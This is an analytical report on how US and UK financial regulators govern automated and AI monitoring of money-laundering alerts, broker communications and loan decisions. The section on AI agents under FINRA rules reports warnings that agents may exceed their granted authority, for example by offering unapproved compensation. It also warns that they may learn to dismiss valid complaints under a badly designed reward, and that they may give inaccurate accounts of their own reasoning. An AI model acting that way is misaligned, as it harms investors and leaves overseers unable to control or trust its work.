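A bank that had properly set up its programme would face major action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. FinCEN's examples include monitoring systems that fail to capture material volumes or types of transactions, and banks that consistently ignore warnings. TD Bank's conduct would fit both examples. A model that wrongly closed a modest share of alerts might not count as such a failure, especially as FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect every illicit transaction.

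FinCEN's proposed rule would take effect 12 months after it becomes final, and three banking agencies issued matching proposals, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. The rule was still a proposal on 10 September, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised a seminar on how to prepare.

Two Republican members of Congress want FinCEN to go further. In a June letter quoted in Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026), they put the cost of compliance at $59 billion a year and blame regulators for "requiring parallel processes that undermine its commercial rationale". If investigators must still read every alert that a model has closed, the bank pays for the model without saving any money on review.

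That complaint is fair if the parallel process is a permanent requirement. During a trial period, though, it probably gives a bank the best evidence available, because it shows which of the closed alerts a person would have escalated. A bank could run automated and human review side by side for some months, then have people read a random sample of closed alerts.

*Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, and two other international bodies have found US efforts inadequate.

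### The proof that SR 11-7 required

A bank also has to know how well its software assesses the payments that do reach it. For 15 years the main US text on this was *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the OCC. It set out supervisory expectations for models of every kind, from loan pricing to stress tests. It defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A model that scores alerts fits this definition.

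Banks had to validate each model, generally using staff who had not built it, did not use it and had no stake in the result. Validation began with the design. For an alert model, the validators would ask why it used certain facts about a customer and whether research or experience supported the choice. They would then monitor the model in use and recheck it when new customers or products, such as Zelle, could make it unreliable. The guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year.

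Validators also had to carry out outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened. This is fairly simple for a model that predicts loan defaults, because the bank eventually learns who repaid. It is harder for an alert model, because the bank rarely learns whether a customer was laundering money. The bank knows what its investigators concluded about the alerts they read, but it learns almost nothing about alerts that nobody opened. Reviewing a large random sample of closed alerts would help.

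FinCEN shares the industry's concern that model risk guidance may be "overly burdensome and ill-fitted" to money-laundering work. The difficulty with outcomes is a better reason to adapt the tests than to drop them. SR 11-7 allowed for cases in which a bank lacked the data for a full validation. The bank then had to give more attention to the model's limitations, tell senior management about them, and consider restricting the model's use or adding other controls.

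The guiding principle was "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. It depended on their incentives, competence and influence, which closely match the incentive, ability and authority in the FSB's 2026 draft definition of meaningful oversight. But the FSB's definition concerns people who oversee an AI system's operation, while effective challenge is aimed at the model, so a bank could let software close thousands of alerts without people reviewing each one and still have people challenge the software.

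### Whether a second model can supply the challenge

Banks sometimes run a second model, called a challenger, on the same data and examine the cases where the two models disagree. If the main model closed an alert that the challenger scored as suspicious, the alert would go to an investigator. The challenger can check every closed alert, which no team of validators could do. SR 11-7 recognised comparisons with alternative estimates as part of ongoing monitoring, and its 2026 replacement also mentions benchmarking against other models.

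A challenger model's independence is harder to establish. If the bank trains both models on its investigators' past decisions, both will learn to ignore whatever the investigators ignored, so their agreement would be little evidence that either is right. Using a different vendor, different data or a different method reduces this risk, but the bank would still have to test whether the two models make different mistakes.

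The challenger's limited influence is another obstacle. A bank could give it some power, for instance by sending all alerts back to human reviewers whenever the two models disagree too often. But someone would still set the disagreement threshold and could later raise it, as staff at Citigroup did with a trading control during the pandemic. The challenger also cannot approve a budget for more investigators or persuade a board to delay a product.

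TD Bank's replacement of its monitoring software shows that a second system can expose gaps in the first but can't make a bank fix them. In 2023 the bank compared the two systems and found that, over a test period of five and a half months, the new one would have monitored about $1 trillion more in wire transfers. The gaps had persisted through years of internal assessments. Between August 2023 and February 2024, executives saw at least four presentations on the difference, but they neither added controls nor told regulators. The bank began to act only after one of its regulators found out.

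The new system was useful because it received payments that the old one did not. A challenger model that took its data from the old system would have missed them too. The comparison provided the critical analysis but could not ensure that anyone acted on it. A second model can therefore supply much of what effective challenge requires, but the bank still needs people with the independence and standing to act on its results.

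### What SR 26-2 changed

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the earlier guidance on model risk, with SR 26-2. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026), also withdraws a 2021 statement on how model risk principles apply to anti-money-laundering systems. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is looser than SR 11-7 in several respects.

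| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Methods covered | Quantitative methods that apply theory to produce estimates | Only complex ones; excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
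| Validators | Generally staff with no role or stake in the model | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Effective challenge depends on | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and standing to bring about change |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

SR 26-2 describes effective challenge as the work of "individuals" and "objective experts". This wording suggests its drafters had people in mind, though they may not have considered whether software could do the job. SR 26-2 also warns that models relying on the same data, assumptions or methods can fail together, which is the main weakness of a challenger model.

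The guidance states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote adds that regulators may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore could not criticize a bank merely for skipping an annual validation, but could act if a badly managed model led the bank to break the Bank Secrecy Act.

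Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models. For any tool it does not cover, a bank should base its controls on its general risk management and governance practices.

A machine-learning model that scores money-laundering alerts falls under SR 26-2. A fixed scenario with a dollar threshold probably does not, unless the bank used statistics to design it. An AI agent that reads the customer's file, writes an explanation and closes the alert is not covered either, even though it would take over more of an investigator's work than the scoring model does. The bank must report suspicious activity whichever of these it uses.

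### Useful flexibility or a missing standard

Supporters of the change can point to industry feedback and OCC comments on the old guidance, SR 11-7. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), these indicated that banks, especially small ones, had to follow it more rigidly than its drafters intended. Annual validation also suits a stable statistical model better than an AI agent whose vendor may update it every few weeks. Detailed guidance on agents written in early 2026 might have been out of date by the end of the year.

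The exclusion also has limits. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads it as leaving generative and agentic AI subject to the general risk management expectations for banks. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) likewise argues that banks must still deal with the risks. Harker (2026) believes that examiners already have some of the tools they need, as he writes in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*.

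The objection is that general duties don't tell a bank what evidence is sufficient. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that bankers have to work out many of the problems of agentic AI for themselves. A bank that wants an agent to close alerts might reasonably ask how many closed alerts its staff should reread, and whether a second agent may do some of the rereading. SR 11-7 did not answer these questions either, but it gave validators a list of tests and strong grounds for demanding them. Under SR 26-2, a validator who objects to an untested agent can cite only the bank's own policies.

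The missing standard seems the more serious problem for automated alert closure. A cautious bank can still apply the tests in SR 26-2 to its agents. The flexibility matters most to a bank that would rather not test, and TD Bank's record shows that such a bank may save money for years before anyone notices.

Regulators have begun to address AI systems not covered by SR 26-2. When the agencies issued SR 26-2, the OCC announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. An OCC framework for bank examiners (2026) covers what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", including agentic systems, in activities such as payments, fraud detection and risk management. It has sections on human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls, testing,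 extensions of model risk management, and independent challenge. Examiners can use it to question a bank about an agent that SR 26-2 leaves out, but it does not create binding rules.

The state regulators' umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies oversee about 79% of US banks, many of them too small for SR 26-2 to be directly relevant. Federal agencies have excluded agentic AI, but state attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

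The effect of these questions will depend on what examiners can do about a poor answer. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks formally. She was concerned about the growing risk from AI in general, but the same limits could affect an examiner who finds that a bank has never checked the alerts its software closes. The examiner might have to wait for evidence of serious harm, which a bank is unlikely to produce if it does not look for missed crimes.

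## Supervision of US brokers under FINRA rules

Brokerage firms have to monitor what their staff write as well as what they trade, because a broker can break the rules with a single message, such as one promising a client a guaranteed return. In the United States, the main rules on this come from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that writes rules for its member firms, examines them and fines them. The SEC approves changes to the rules. For almost twenty years FINRA has let firms use software to choose which messages a person reads, but it has not set a numerical limit on how many bad messages the software may miss.

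### What Rule 3110 requires

The central rule, FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, requires each firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance with applicable securities laws and regulations" and with FINRA's own rules. The standard applies to the design of the system, so one missed message does not by itself put a firm in breach.

The firm must appoint registered principals, who are managers registered with FINRA to supervise others, and give them the authority to do so. Taken literally, the rule requires "review by a registered principal, evidenced in writing, of all transactions" in the firm's securities business. Principals must also conduct the firm's reviews of internal messages and outside correspondence.

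Rule 3110 also covers incentive, the element of meaningful oversight that the EU's trading rules leave out. Supervisors generally may not supervise their own activities, report to the people they supervise, or depend on those people for their pay. The firm must also guard against conflicts of interest arising from the revenue a supervised broker brings in.

Under the rule's supplementary material, a firm does not have to examine each transaction in detail if it uses a reasonably designed, risk-based system to focus on the most likely and most serious violations. It may take a similar approach to most messages. A principal may delegate parts of message review to unregistered people but remains responsible for the result. Written evidence of the review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on a significant problem, and "merely opening a communication is not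 sufficient review".

FINRA's recent changes to the rule have mostly concerned offices and inspections. For example, it plans to make a pilot of remote inspections permanent (Shaw, 2026, *FINRA moves to make remote inspections permanent for brokerages*).

### How software came to choose the messages

One of FINRA's predecessors used to require firms to review all their brokers' correspondence about soliciting or executing trades. Email made that impractical, and in 1998 the rules changed to let firms design their own procedures. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007) explained how a firm might use software.

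The main tool was keyword search. A firm compiled a list of words and phrases, called a lexicon, and software flagged every message that contained one. FINRA told firms to keep the list confidential, evaluate it periodically and make sure the search could skip standard disclaimers. Otherwise the software would flag every email with a footer stating that the firm "does not guarantee" returns. A firm could leave some flagged messages unread as long as it recorded its reasons.

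The other method was random sampling. FINRA set no minimum percentage, but the sample had to be reasonable for the firm's size and business, and a firm might need a larger sample for a broker with a disciplinary record. FINRA suggested combining the two methods because each had weaknesses. Keyword search at the time could not read encrypted files or text inside images, and a broker could avoid the words likely to trigger it. Firms that relied on automated tools had to understand such limitations and consider what further review was needed as a result.

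One trade group objected to including text messages, which most surveillance systems could not capture, and wanted each firm to decide based on risk whether to supervise them. FINRA refused because the duty to supervise depends on a message's content and audience, not its form. A broker therefore cannot leave a channel unsupervised just because its software cannot read it, as TD Bank in effect did with whole types of payment.

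FINRA included much of this approach in Rule 3110, which took effect in December 2014. The table shows how the current rules divide the work between human reviewers and automated systems.

| Item | Can it go unread? | What people must still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correspondence with complaints, customer instructions or matters involving funds and securities | No | A principal reviews it and leaves a record |
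| Other correspondence | Yes, under risk-based procedures | Train staff, keep records of the training, and check that staff follow the procedures |
| Internal messages on subjects that no rule singles out | Yes | Decide how much review the business needs |
| Messages flagged by keyword | Some of them | Record why the firm does not read them all |
| Transactions | Most need no detailed review | A principal runs a risk-based review; the firm promptly investigates suspected insider trading or manipulation |

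The first row is harder to apply than it looks, because a person or software has to read an email to know that it contains a complaint. The 2007 notice lets a firm choose automated review, manual review or a mixture, so software may do the sorting. But if the software misclassifies a complaint as harmless, the principal never sees an email that the rule required the firm to identify. Whether the firm has then broken the rule probably depends on how carefully it chose and tested the software.

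### What FINRA has added about AI

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) applied the same rule to generative AI. If a firm uses it to review correspondence, for instance, the firm's procedures "should address" technology governance, including model risk management, data privacy and integrity, and the model's reliability and accuracy. According to Debevoise's *FINRA Issues Brief Reminder on Managing Generative AI Risk in Supervisory Tools* (2024), the notice covers both vendor tools and tools a firm builds itself.

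In its most recent annual oversight report, FINRA uses a weaker verb, writing that the procedures of a firm that relies on such tools "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy (FINRA, 2025). Yet the report's suggestions about monitoring are more detailed than the previous year's, as Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) points out. They include keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version was used and when, and having people check outputs for errors and bias.

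Neither document creates new legal requirements, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the annual report as a sign that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or quality-control testing. That seems right, since a brokerage firm with neither would struggle to explain why its system was reasonably designed.

### Replacing keyword search with a language model

Suppose a brokerage firm's staff send and receive 200,000 messages a day, and 200 of them need a principal's attention. The firm wants to replace its keyword search with a language model that reads every message and flags the suspicious ones. The figures below are invented to illustrate what the firm would have to find out.

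| | Keyword search | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages flagged a day | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Full-time reviewers, at a minute a message | 19 | 5 |
| Problem messages caught | 120 | 170 |
| Problem messages missed | 80 | 30 |
| Messages no person reads | 192,000 | 198,000 |

On these figures, the model is the better monitor, even though people read less. But until the firm tested the model, it would know only the number of flags and the staffing costs, which would show a large saving whether or not the model worked.

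The firm could start testing the new system by running it alongside the old keyword search, as a bank might with money-laundering alerts, and having reviewers read every message that either one flags. Messages flagged only by the keyword search would show what the firm would miss if it switched that search off. Proofpoint, which sells compliance software, recommends sampling both flagged and random messages and tracking the overall flagging rate.

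As in the lending example, random samples find few misses. Here, reading 1,000 unflagged messages every working day would find about three a month. A seeded test, in which staff insert known violations and count how many the model misses, is faster. The firm could include past complaints, promises of profit that avoid the word "guarantee", screenshots of text, and messages in every language it uses with customers. However, staff can only insert the kinds of misconduct they have thought of.

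The firm should also compare the number of messages sent on each channel with the number that reached the model. *Jaime Arroyave Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, a letter to FINRA about a later proposal, argues that supervision starts with capturing communications, because a firm cannot review what it has not captured.

Rule 3110 requires a firm to amend its written procedures promptly when its supervisory system changes. The new procedures would have to name the individuals responsible for each review, as FINRA's *Supervision* advises. They should also state what the model is meant to detect, which files it cannot process, and why the firm chose its score threshold for flagging messages.

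The firm needs to record the reviewer's name, the date and any significant action for each of the 2,000 messages that people review. The other 198,000 have no reviewer, so the firm should not log them as reviewed by a principal just because the model cleared them. To justify leaving them unread, it relies on the risk-based provision, which also requires it to train staff and follow up.

FINRA's rule has no special procedure for approving a model, whereas EU trading rules require a designated person to authorise each algorithm. The annual report suggests a formal approval process involving both business and technology experts. The principal in charge of message review should be among those who sign off, after seeing the estimated number of misses. The IT department cannot take over that responsibility. If the vendor updates the model, it would be sensible to repeat the seeded test before relying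 on the new version.

The firm might then want the model to close some of the 2,000 flags too. The 2007 notice allows this to some extent, since it doesn't require firms to read every keyword hit. But a principal must review any message the model has identified as a complaint. Approving a page of the model's summaries with one click would be weak evidence of that review, since even opening each message is not enough.

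### When automated surveillance failed

FINRA has punished firms for neglecting keyword systems after installing them. Behavox's *FINRA Fine for Raymond James a Timely Reminder of How to Supervise* reports that Raymond James did not regularly test its keyword list and had no procedure for doing so. The firm added and removed keywords only to reduce false alarms, not to look for new kinds of risk. TD Bank adjusted its monitoring in much the same way.

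Human review failed at Raymond James as well. Branch managers reviewed emails on an "honor system" in which brokers chose which of their own emails the managers saw, so a dishonest broker could leave out the incriminating ones. Even a poor keyword search has the advantage that brokers do not choose which emails it selects.

A second case, over conduct in 2013, concerned software that flagged too few useful messages. Behavox's *Your System is Not Enough* reports that FINRA indicated a review must produce a meaningful sample of flagged messages. Behavox sells surveillance software, so it has an interest in drawing this lesson, but the 2007 notice already contained the same test. In the example, the firm's new model flags a quarter as many messages as its old search did. An examiner could see that as neglect unless the firm can show that the model catches more real problems.

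### Agents that act on what they read

A language model that flags messages leaves the next step to a person, but an AI agent might open the customer's file, draft a reply to a complaint, send it and close the case. In its annual report, FINRA warns that agents may act without human validation or approval and may exceed the authority their user intended to give them. For example, an agent could offer a customer compensation that nobody at the firm had approved. FINRA also warns that agents may mishandle sensitive data or lack the specialist knowledge a task requires, and that a badly designed reward could lead them to make decisions that harm investors. An agent rewarded for closing complaints quickly, for example, might learn to dismiss valid ones.

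Another risk on the list, and the hardest to reconcile with Rule 3110, is that an agent's reasoning over many steps can be difficult to trace or explain. The rule depends on written evidence of who reviewed what and what they did about it. A log can show that an agent opened six files and closed the case without showing why it classified the complaint as baseless, and an explanation the agent writes afterwards may not be accurate.

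FINRA suggests firms consider how to monitor an AI agent's access to systems and data, where to have a human in the loop, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. For example, a firm could let an agent gather documents and draft replies freely, but block it from sending anything until a principal has approved the text. These are only suggestions, and FINRA is still collecting information. In January its chief regulatory operations officer asked firms how they were approaching agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

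### The 2026 proposal to end mandatory pre-approval

FINRA still requires human review mainly for advertising. With some exceptions, a principal must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. A retail communication is written material that goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days, such as a brochure or a post on the firm's website.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes to drop the blanket requirement that a principal approve retail communications in advance. Each firm would decide which communications need that approval, considering factors such as the product's complexity, the preparer's qualifications and whether the material makes a recommendation. A firm that did not review everything beforehand would have to train its staff, monitor compliance and keep evidence that it had done so. Principals would still have to review research reports for retail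 customers before publication.

AI is part of the reason for the change. Commenters had told FINRA that requiring a principal's approval did not fit with extensive use of AI to supervise, review or approve communications. FINRA accepts that generative AI tools can be part of a reasonably designed system if firms have "vetted, tested and monitored" them. It also wants to stop requiring a principal to approve certain late allocations of bulk orders, a check it considers of limited use in an automated environment.

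The notice contains unusually good evidence about human review. Firms must have a principal approve certain retail communications and then file them with FINRA, whose staff check them. The notice's figures cover 2023 to 2025.

| Filings | Number | Share that did not fully comply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| Of these, from firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |

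If firms followed the rules, a principal had approved all of these communications, including about 17,000 that were already in use when FINRA's staff found fault with them. Some of the faults were only technical, and the figures do not show how many bad advertisements principals stopped. The figures still suggest that a principal's approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears, especially at a new firm.

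They do not show that software would do better. But the filings would make a good test, because FINRA's staff send the firm a letter on each one, stating whether it complied and, if not, why. Few other areas of supervision offer so many cases with an outside judgment. A large firm could run an AI reviewer over its past filings and compare the results with its principals' approvals and FINRA's findings.

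Comments closed on 11 September, and the existing rule applies until the SEC approves a change. In *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Mannello, a principal who supervises advertising, supports the proposal because it would let firms direct their reviewers to the communications where review is most useful. Arroyave also supports it, but says it gives too little guidance on how to govern the technology that would do the work.

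### Whether "reasonably designed" is enough

The industry has long favoured rules that do not name a technology. Most of the 16 letters about the draft of the 2007 notice supported its flexible approach, and Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and the main securities trade association were among those that praised it as balanced, flexible or technologically neutral. The notice's advice to know a tool's limits and keep evaluating it still applies, as much to a language model as to a keyword list. Rule 3110 also covers generative AI without amendment, while US banking regulators left generative AI out of SR 26-2.

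A numerical rule could easily have been worse. If FINRA had required firms to read a random 5% of their messages, the firm in the example would have needed about 24 reviewers to read 10,000 messages a day, and they would have found around ten of the 200 problems. Five reviewers working with the language model would have found 170. Small firms, which told FINRA in 2007 that they might not be able to afford search software, would also have had less freedom to design a review system that suited them.

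A firm cannot tell from Rule 3110 or the notices whether its monitoring system is good enough. They don't specify whether missing 30 problem messages out of 200 is acceptable, or whether it matters that the old system missed 80. Under the Market Access Rule, a broker can at least check an order against a dollar limit. A firm may find out whether its monitoring was adequate only after the system misses a serious case, when any threshold will look too lax. This uncertainty could discourage careful firms from adopting a better monitor. It also lets careless firms describe almost anything as reasonable until an examiner asks for the tests.

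Raymond James was an easy case because it had no regular tests. The standard works well enough against that kind of neglect, but it is much less helpful for judging a firm that tests its model, knows roughly how much the model misses, and keeps using it. Many firms will be in that position if they follow FINRA's advice.

FINRA could narrow this gap while keeping its rules neutral. It could require any firm that leaves messages unread to estimate how many violations it misses, using whatever method suits its business, and to have a principal sign the estimate. FINRA would not have to set a maximum miss rate. After a few years of examinations, it would know what rates similar firms achieve, and a firm with a much higher rate would have to explain why.

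## Named managers who answer for automated oversight in the United Kingdom and Singapore

Outside algorithmic trading, financial regulators in the United Kingdom and Singapore have few rules on whether a person or a machine should check a firm's decisions. They focus more on who inside the firm answers for the result. Under its financial regulators' rules, a British bank could let its monitor clear 49,000 loan decisions a day if the senior manager responsible took reasonable steps to keep the bank within the rules. It is hard to work out what those steps are when the monitor is an AI model.

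### How the British regime assigns responsibility

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, after which British regulators struggled to hold individual executives responsible for their banks' failures. It took effect for banks in 2016 and now covers most regulated financial firms. The most senior managers need approval from the FCA or the PRA before they start. Firms themselves certify less senior staff whose work could cause serious harm.

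Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, a formal document that sets out what they are accountable for. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes the manager's obligation as taking "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their area of responsibility. Sheldon Mills wrote the review as an executive director of the FCA, whose board had asked him to study how AI would change retail finance.

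The legal basis for penalties is the duty of responsibility in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. To act against a senior manager under it, the regulator must prove that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. A 2013 law would have made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament changed this in 2016. If an automated monitor misses 100 bad loan decisions, its manager is therefore in breach only if the bank broke a rule and she did too little to prevent it.

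The PRA has applied a similar test to technology that a manager did not build. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on the supplier's assurance that it was ready to run the platform. In 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620 under a conduct rule that also requires reasonable steps, partly because he had not made sure that TSB obtained enough evidence that the supplier was ready. A manager who switches on an AI monitor because its vendor vouches for it would take a similar risk. Such cases are rare, so managers have few precedents.

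It may also be unclear which manager is responsible. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that many people may help approve, introduce and monitor an AI tool. The FCA and the PRA have told Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms do not need a dedicated senior manager for AI. At many firms, the focus will probably fall on the chief operations officer, who normally runs technology.

That works better for a payroll system than for a monitor. At the bank in the lending example, the chief operations officer would know whether the monitor was running, but the head of lending would know more about which refusals were wrong, and the chief risk officer would have a view on how many mistakes the bank could tolerate. If no statement of responsibilities covers the monitor's error rate, each of them could reasonably assume that someone else was responsible for it. Making the head of lending solely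 responsible would create the conflict of interest that FINRA's rules try to avoid, because the monitor checks the business she runs.

### What reasonable steps might look like

Relying on software is not in itself a failure. PA Consulting notes that the regime has never required senior managers to do everything personally and already allows for delegation, outsourcing and complex technology. But a manager who delegates checks to loan officers can ask one of them why he let a particular refusal through, while a manager who uses an AI monitor depends mainly on tests of the software.

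Suppose the bank's chief risk officer is responsible for the monitor. Before the bank relies on it, she could have staff who did not build it run a seeded test with 300 loan decisions that experienced officers agree are wrong. If the monitor flags 240 of them, it misses about a fifth of errors of that kind. She could then ask the board whether the bank should accept that miss rate, which the board could not usefully discuss without the estimate.

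She would also need to find out when the figure changes. The bank could repeat the test every quarter and after each vendor update, and agree in advance what to do if the monitor flags fewer than 225 of the 300. A bank that relied on the monitor would probably no longer employ enough reviewers to return to full human review. It would be more realistic to slow down lending, or to hold back the refusals most likely to be wrong until someone had read them. Someone also needs to be responsible for changes to the monitor's settings, as Citigroup's loosened trading control showed.

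A test of the monitor does not assess the officers who read its flags. Mills warns that firms will need to do more than say that a person remains in the loop. They will have to be clear about what that person should do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, and how the firm records challenges and escalates problems. According to the consultancy Oliver Wyman's (2025) summary of an industry roundtable, firms want monitoring that covers both model and human performance, with defined triggers for escalation.

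The bank could do this by letting the flagged test cases go on to the officers' queue. If officers corrected only half of the 240, the whole process would catch 120 of the 300 errors, or 40%. A manager who had seen only the monitor's score of 80% would greatly overestimate how well the bank was protected.

### Model risk and the Bank of England's roundtables

No British rule sets out those steps for a loan monitor. The nearest standard is the PRA's Supervisory Statement 1/23 (SS1/23) on model risk management, which took effect in May 2024 and resembles SR 11-7, the former US guidance. The PRA expects banks to keep an inventory of their models, rank them by risk, have independent staff validate them, and restrict those with known weaknesses. It also expects banks to make a senior manager responsible for the whole framework, which connects SS1/23 to the SM&CR.

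The PRA's principles cover all types of model, including those that use AI and machine learning, according to slides it showed to banks' risk officers (Bank of England, 2025). This is broader than the new US guidance, SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI. But British firms still disagree about what counts as a model. Oliver Wyman's summary mentions debate over whether the term includes agents' behaviour, and over firms' incentives to classify tools in or out of scope to control their workload. A bank that decided its monitor was not a model could save money on validation, but its senior manager would lose the evidence she would need if something went wrong.

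SS1/23 also covers only 23 of the more than 1,300 firms that the PRA regulates, according to a 2024 post on Finextra, although those 23 include the major banks and building societies. Senior managers at other firms are just as accountable for a monitor but have less guidance on how to validate it.

In late 2025 the Bank of England, which includes the PRA, held three roundtables with regulated firms about what was holding back their use of AI. One was for challenger banks and larger banks focused on the UK, one for global systemically important banks, and one for insurers. The summary published in February (Bank of England, 2026) mostly reports what the firms said, without naming them.

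The firms supported the PRA's approach, and several described SS1/23 as pragmatic. Several also said that their traditional way of validating models, which emphasises understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, would become unworkable as generative and agentic AI spread and systems grew more complex. The firms also discussed how agentic AI challenges the idea of a human in the loop. Several participants wanted risk management to focus more on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of whole AI systems.

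The Bank did not endorse these views in its summary. Its own comments explained why it had held the meetings and, in footnotes, referred firms to the PRA's slides and the ICO's data protection guidance. A separate statement, apparently from the PRA and reposted by regalert.today, goes slightly further. It lists, among the useful insights from the roundtables, the need for risk management to evolve as firms deploy more complex AI. This accepts the firms' description of the problem but does not commit the PRA to their solution, let alone to letting them remove people from particular checks.

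Members of a forum that the Bank of England and the FCA run with industry raised the same concern in February. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record them saying that keeping a human in the loop may become harder as firms adopt agents.

The firms have a good argument for testing outcomes. A seeded test works even if nobody can explain how the monitor reached its answers, and a senior manager is much more likely to understand the result than a description of a neural network. But most participants saw no need yet for detailed guidance or rules specific to AI. Some wanted the PRA to share examples of good and bad practice. Participants wanted testing to count for more, but their position would mostly leave each firm to decide how much testing was enough.

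### Where the Mills Review expects strain

Mills received 140 written submissions, and no firm argued for changing the regime's model of accountability. His review, published in July 2026, describes five levels of AI autonomy and considers how well the senior managers part of the regime would work at each.

| Level and human role | Example from compliance work | Effect on senior managers' accountability |
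| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Operator | Analyst asks AI to summarise a customer's file | Works well |
| 2. Collaborator | Investigator and AI build a money-laundering case together | Works well |
| 3. Consultant | AI leads the sorting of alerts and proposes which to escalate | Works well, but people may need to challenge the AI effectively |
| 4. Approver | AI investigates and drafts a suspicious activity report; analyst approves it | Clear, but oversight becomes more challenging |
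| 5. Observer | AI changes its detection methods and pursues investigations; people watch for drift | Clear, but harder to exercise; firms may struggle to show meaningful human control |

The approver is a human in the loop, and the observer is a human on the loop. Mills expects the main difficulty to arise at these two levels, where a model's opacity and gradual changes in its behaviour could make it hard to identify who was responsible for an outcome in practice.

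For automated oversight, the difficulty probably begins at level three. If people read only the alerts that the AI proposes to escalate, the AI has replaced human review of the rest, as in the lending example. The manager in charge needs to know how many suspicious alerts the AI leaves out, even though the review places this use among those the regime handles well.

Mills also argues for personal accountability on grounds that apply especially to AI. Firms in a technological race might treat fines as a cost of growth, but a senior manager is less likely to see a penalty against herself that way. He expects better assurance tools, including checks before and after deployment, to make reasonable steps easier to take. He recommends, among other things, that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show they have taken those steps, and expect firms to test AI in operation and detect when a system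 moves outside its expected bounds.

The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, welcomed the review and called the regulator's existing approach critical to keeping pace with AI. That approach relies on the senior managers regime and on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Alder announced no new rules, but the FCA said it would publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year.

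The review recommends that the FCA use automated oversight itself. AI would continuously monitor firms and markets and flag possible problems, while FCA staff would still decide when to intervene. The FCA would then have to find out what its own software misses, much as it expects banks to do with theirs.

### The request for clearer guidance

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the assurance it expects from senior managers when AI harms consumers. The Committee's report quotes the FCA's David Geale as saying individuals are "on the hook" for such harm. Aveni, which sells compliance software to financial firms, complained that the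 FCA had confirmed managers' responsibility without telling them what they had to do.

The industry has been less united. When the Bank and the FCA consulted on AI in 2022, respondents considered existing governance structures and the SM&CR sufficient, according to the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023). More recently, members of the industry group TheCityUK wanted targeted clarification of how the regime applies to AI. Some favoured non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others wanted further guidance only where there was evidence of a problem. The UK government and both regulators also aim to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability robust, according to the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*.

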